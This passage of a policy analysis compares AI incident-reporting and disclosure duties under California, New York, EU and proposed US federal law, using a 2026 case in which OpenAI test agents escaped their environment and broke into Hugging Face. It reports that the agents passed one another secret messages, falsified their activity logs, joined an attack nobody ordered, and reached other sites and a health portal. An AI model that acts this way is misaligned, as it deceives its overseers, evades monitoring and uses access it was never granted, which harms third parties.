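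California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. Midas could compare the two documents and make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both. It could not have done so if OpenAI had sent them to a regulator in confidence, as EU signatories do with their Model Reports.

### Who learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, and when?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. Agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not released, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

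Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing, according to KQED. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the public disclosure dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and reports it to the FBI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent attacked it |
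| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that SB 53 didn't require a report |
| Late August | Outside investigators publish their findings |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI specific questions about incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives OpenAI's replies |

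Even if SB 53 had clearly applied, it would have allowed slower disclosure. It gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, so OpenAI could have waited until early August to tell the state what Hugging Face had partly announced in mid-July.

The fifteen attorneys general, whose letter the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, took their facts from press reports and the companies' own statements. They asked OpenAI to keep 11 kinds of records, including those on earlier unauthorised access by its models and on employees' concerns about safeguards. They also asked it to stop this type of test until it could show that it can run one safely. California and New York were not among the fifteen states, and the letter cites consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. A lawsuit under those laws could reveal far more than an SB 53 report, which needs only a short description of the incident.

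### Did the break-in meet California's definition?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury or harm on a very large scale, and nobody has suggested that the break-in caused either. The fourth is deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, divided it into three elements:

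- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. They thought this possible, but public reports at the time didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. They thought this arguably true, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
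- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest to show, since there was no injury and little financial loss.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The evidence on the first element became stronger in late August, when two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Snow had answered before that report appeared.

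The third element is still difficult to judge. The state's reading is probably right, because the risk has to be one of harm on a far larger scale, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. But one could argue that the incident demonstrates increased risk, because about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and the definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control. A cautious developer might have filed a report anyway.

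Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's design because developers often can't tell whether a model deceived them until they investigate, so a duty that depends on proven deception comes too late to prompt the investigation. They would require developers to report surprising events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the existing approach for basing rules on demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment. That defence is weaker against a short confidential report than against a ban or a licence, because a report takes little effort and doesn't restrict what companies do.

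Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition as the California and New York laws, so a similar break-in next year would raise the same doubt in all three states. It might not in New York if the state's regulator uses its power to add to the reporting rules.

The state might also have learned of the incident through OpenAI's confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But the act sets no minimum for the assessments behind those summaries. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has less reason to examine a risk closely if it would otherwise have no duty to report it.

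### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests, and Meta later disclosed an incident of its own. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the public hadn't known about. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. Access to a health portal might expose very private information, but SB 53 doesn't treat a loss of privacy as an injury. Unless someone was physically hurt, the incident would qualify only if it met all three elements of the deception category, and no public fact clearly satisfies the third. Reports under SB 53 go to California's government, so any duty to tell the Australian government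 would have to come from Australian law.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low number of incident reports can't settle that, because the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that a developer could have several alarming incidents in a year and comply fully without reporting any.

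OpenAI asked California that month to strengthen the act. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face incident fits that description well. In the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring but not for a duty to report or publish such an incident. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) also suggested that stricter rules could help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

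State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill would also have required yearly audits by outsiders, who might have found problems that no incident report described.

### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

The most detailed public account of the break-in exists because OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, which no law required. The company limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them.

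The public therefore learned a lot about the agents but much less about the company. For example, readers know that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, but not whether OpenAI's managers responded properly to the warnings in May, which Calvin regards as an open question.

SB 53's redaction rules didn't apply because the act doesn't require this document, so OpenAI had no duty to describe or justify the limits. The investigators described them anyway, so readers at least know which questions have no independent answer. Readers get no such warning when a transparency report omits a subject.

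### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and began using them within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

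According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers that included some of the most advanced, and asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. These companies apparently hadn't met the duty to publish that summary a year after it began, although some may have been relying on the grace period for older models.

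Each request was titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. Article 91 gives the Commission the power to question model developers, and the Act lets it fine a developer that doesn't comply with an Article 91 request. Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding, which seems right if they relied on Article 91.

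Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

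Her account suggests that the EU's wider duty works better than California's, but still not well. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies to both companies, but outsiders can't check whether they met it because the reports are confidential. A deadline also doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

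Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exemption applies to a break-in during an internal test, however much damage it caused.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing. The official said the rules do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and thinks this happened with Hugging Face.

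The Commission has three other arguments. First, the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", although it is a stretch to describe an accidental escape that way. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Third, if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for unreleased models wouldn't obviously protect OpenAI's handling of it, even in a test with the usual safeguards switched off. The third argument doesn't apply to the unreleased model, which outsiders know least about.

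A formal case might settle the question. In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, which it had received on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission had imposed no penalty by then.

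The AI Office has also added ways to learn what companies leave out. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a reporting channel for businesses that build on a model, and a whistleblower tool, which an employee could now use to tell the Office directly about an unreported escape.

### Chinese developers

The August requests also went to Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48. The Commission hasn't named those companies, and all recipients' answers are confidential.

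Chinese developers publish some safety results without a legal duty to do so. DeepSeek's September 2025 paper on its R1 model in *Nature* included safety tests, mostly of harmful content and of attempts to get past the model's safeguards. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published broader tests of Chinese and American models that covered biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication.

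The laboratory's report suggests that Chinese officials don't treat every result about dangerous capabilities as a state secret, since a state-backed laboratory probably wouldn't have published these results if they did. But the laboratory chose what to test and what to release, so readers can't tell from the report whether officials have classified a worse result from another laboratory. It is also a research report, whereas California requires a developer to give an account of its own model before releasing it.

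### What the confidential reports still hide

Several basic facts about 2026 remain unavailable to the public:

- how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California
- what OpenAI and other large developers have told the state about models that only their staff use
- what the Model Reports in Brussels contain beyond any published summary, and whether anyone removed material under a national security law
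- which incidents OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the AI Office, and how soon

Snow's statement shows that his office saw no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, but not whether OpenAI told the office anything in confidence, so the first gap remains.

California's anonymised annual reports start in 2027. If the first one contains no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing met the legal definition or whether a developer failed to report something that did.

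## Could shared standards, exchanges between regulators or federal law remove the conflicts?

Governments could make these laws fit together better by accepting each other's reports, exchanging reports confidentially or, in the United States, replacing the state laws with a federal one. The first two would save developers some work and inform more officials, but they would not change what developers must publish. A federal law could improve or worsen what the public gets to read.

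### Accepting another government's standard

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and it must be substantially equivalent to the state's rules or stricter. A developer can comply with California's incident rules by notifying the office and meeting the federal standard, but it then violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Because guidance documents qualify, a developer that chooses this option could be legally bound in California to follow federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

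The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might learn less than it does now. New York's law has a similar clause, but it also requires developers to send the state copies of whatever they report to federal authorities, according to DWT.

Both clauses cover incident reporting, not publication. In the California Legislature's text, meeting the federal standard counts as compliance with "this section", which deals with incidents. The preceding section contains the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to send summaries about internal use. The wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* also ties New York's clause to incident reporting. A developer with the biological weapons result would still have to publish its summary, even if a federal agency had accepted a full account of the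 test.

Neither California nor New York can accept an EU report in place of its own, because their laws allow only federal standards as a substitute. Even without that limit, the EU's Code of Practice might not qualify, because most of its incident deadlines are longer than New York's and it sets no deadline for reporting deception that does no harm. A US agency could issue guidance that follows the Code and closes these gaps, and one report might then satisfy the EU and both states.

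A better candidate is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill is stricter than either state's law because developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. But as introduced, it would also override the states' reporting rules, so there would be no state requirement for a federal report to satisfy. Equivalence would matter only if Congress passed a version that let state laws stand.

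A federal law could make the conflict worse for a Chinese developer whose records are in China. A federal agency that can penalise developers is more likely than California's emergency office to count as a foreign law enforcement body under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law.

Shared definitions could make more findings public. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, considering similar thresholds in international standards. If the Legislature lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 operations to the EU's 10^25, a large developer with a model between the two would have to start publishing its results. But the department must also align with any federal definition that is consistent with the California act's purposes, and the FRONTIER Act keeps 10^26.

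### Exchanging reports in confidence

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and follow any relevant international and trade agreements, and the EU side must have a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign regulator that guarantees adequate protection. Article 78(5) doesn't mention asking the developer first.

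The American states have different rules:

| Who shares | What it may share | With whom | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission and EU member states | Confidential information obtained under the AI Act | Regulators outside the EU | A confidentiality arrangement |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and protected employees' reports | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security |
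| New York's Department of Financial Services | Incident reports | Other governmental entities, including the state's attorney general | The department considers it appropriate |

California's list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign governments, so the state has no express power to send an incident report to the EU's AI Office. New York's wording is broad enough to include the AI Office, although its only example is domestic. Neither state's sharing rule mentions the summaries of risks from internal use.

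A report can also lose some of its protection when regulators share it. California's exemption from its public records law doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy. If someone requested that copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act, the agency would have to rely on that law's own exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act addresses this problem by requiring a confidentiality arrangement before any exchange.

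It is also unclear which US bodies the Commission could share information with. Article 78(5) refers to the "regulatory authorities of third countries". New York's DIGIT could arguably qualify because it writes rules, but California's emergency office is harder to describe as a regulator. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be a more natural partner.

Regulators already have confidentiality arrangements for other products. In 2017 the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a commitment that lets the FDA share full inspection reports on medicines with the EU, including trade secrets. For AI, the EU belongs to a network of government safety institutes, launched in November 2024, that has run joint tests. Membership alone doesn't allow the Commission to send another government a Model Report, because institutes can test a public model together without exchanging company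 secrets. Article 78 doesn't require the Commission to publish its confidentiality arrangements, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has one that covers AI.

If the Commission had an arrangement with a US federal agency, the AI Office could send it the graduates' scores, the test questions and the method from the weapons example. American officials would learn much more than SB 53 makes public, but no more information would be published. Sharing might also make developers more cautious about what they write in a Model Report, particularly if they feared that a regulator in a rival country might receive it next.

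Exchanges between regulators could, however, remove the one conflict that already exists in the text of the laws, over evaluation records stored in China. Article 36 tells Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An agreement between the EU and China could let the AI Office request the records from Chinese officials, so that the developer wouldn't have to break one government's law to obey the other's.

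Accounting provides a precedent. Chinese secrecy rules had long stopped American inspectors from examining audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. The two countries signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the US audit regulator announced that it had complete access. Reaching that point took years of dispute and a threat to remove the companies from American exchanges, and AI regulators have no comparable leverage yet.

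A confidential exchange between regulators cannot resolve the conflict for the Chinese developer whose weapons result officials have classified, because California requires that developer to tell the public about the result.

### Attempts to override the state laws

When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. The attempts so far have come mainly from the White House and federal agencies.

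In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 20 March 2026, the White House released a national policy framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a challenge.

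Neither document suspends a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions, which suggests that its drafters saw the same limit.

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. This theory seems weak against SB 53 as long as no federal statute regulates catastrophic risks from frontier models. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled on their suits.

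Political pressure has achieved more than legal argument. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state's Senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

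Congress has been reluctant to override state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. A letter from 203 state lawmakers opposed the ban. The FRONTIER Act, which followed a month later, is narrower and has no such time limit. In September it was still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

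### What the FRONTIER Act would change

As introduced, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The first expressly includes test results and methods. A state could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, since they took effect in January 2026, but a court would probably side with the developer. The bill bans enforcement as well as adoption, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

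The bill would replace most of what it removes. Large developers would still have to publish a framework, and each transparency report would still cover risk assessments and their results. Several details would be different:

- A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up with $400 million in annual revenue and a worrying nerve agent result could therefore have to publish that result for the first time.
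- Developers could also redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". But they would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so officials could check each redaction.
- A developer that first released a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could delay its public report until a wider release, as long as the Under Secretary received the report immediately. SB 53 has no such exception.
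- The ban on false statements would cover only what developers knowingly misstate in their transparency reports. A misleading blog post would fall outside it, although general state laws against deception could still apply.

Like SB 53, the bill allows redactions to comply with federal or state law but doesn't mention foreign law. A Chinese developer with a classified result would therefore face the same conflict, now with the federal government. The maximum penalty would be higher because each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

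Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary in confidence, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but not incident reports, so developers would need to rely on the Act's general exemptions for those.

The bill could also create a gap in disclosure, because its override of state laws has no delayed start, while the duty to publish a federal framework begins at least a year after enactment. During that year, a developer might argue that it has no framework and therefore no assessments to report. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

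### What would no longer be published?

If the state duties disappeared and Congress did not replace them, the EU's Code would be the main source of any duty to publish safety results. The Code requires a summary only where one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The table assumes that the developer sells in the EU, and its last column describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, once its duties have begun.

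| Information | Under the current state laws | With only the EU's duties | With the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons result for a new flagship model from a signatory of the Code | Published by release | Published if necessary, with no deadline | Published by release |
| The same result from a large developer that hasn't signed | Published by release | Not required | Published by release |
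| How far outside evaluators took part | Published | Not required | Published |
| Notice that the developer has redacted something | Published | Not required | Published |
| Outside audit of whether the developer followed its framework | Not required in California or New York | Not required | Published with redactions |
| Individual incident reports | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |

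The largest loss would come from developers that haven't signed the Code. Meta, for instance, would have no general duty to publish a weapons result anywhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would have to publish a summary only when Measure 10.2 of the Code required it. Even that duty wouldn't apply to a new model that a developer kept out of Europe.

Most of these companies would probably keep publishing system cards, as they did before SB 53. But they could leave out an embarrassing result with much less legal risk. Outsiders would lose the promises they can now hold a developer to, and the public would lose the states' annual incident totals.

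A complete loss looks unlikely soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. It cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. By the end of November, her office had published a summary of the new version but not its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

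Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January must start again, and the president could veto a version he considers too strict. For now, SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January.

A federal minimum of this kind would create disputes, because someone would have to decide which state rules are stricter. California's 15-day deadline is clearly weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its redaction rules are stricter than the July bill's because they don't mention risk-prevention mechanisms. A developer might have to follow the federal deadline and California's redaction rules for the same model.

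### Outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent third-party audits, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the main difference between it and the other state laws. California's AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors. A register can help people find out who is auditing, but not what an auditor found.

Audits of this kind mostly check whether a company did what it promised. An auditor might find that a developer skipped a biology test its framework required, which transparency and incident reports might not show. How much the public learns depends on whether the developer has to publish the audit. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a summary of each yearly audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

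### Publicity, secrecy or a single rule?

Supporters of wider publication argue that outsiders can't hold companies or regulators to account for things they don't know about. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the FRONTIER Act, which Houchin co-sponsors, would keep reports of such incidents confidential.

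There is good reason to keep detailed accounts confidential. They can help the next attacker, and a company that expects every bad result to become public may run fewer tests or describe them more vaguely. These are much stronger reasons to withhold methods and unfixed weaknesses than to withhold the fact that a model crossed a threshold.

Supporters of confidential reports can cite the EU, where the AI Office receives test questions and transcripts that no developer would publish. But the public then has to trust the regulator to read the reports, understand them and act, because outsiders can't check a confidential report the way the Midas Project checked OpenAI's published documents.

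The case for a single national rule is mainly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warns that differing state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

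That figure covers state AI laws in general and has little to do with safety summaries. SB 53 applies to a handful of companies, and they can write one transparency report for both California and New York. The cost argument will become stronger if more states add their own audits or definitions, as Illinois has begun to do.

The more serious objection to a single rule is that it would stop states from acting when Congress doesn't. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, said of a proposed three-year ban that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and Butler would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections. They disagree with the industry mainly about how strict a national rule for these findings should be and whether states may go further.
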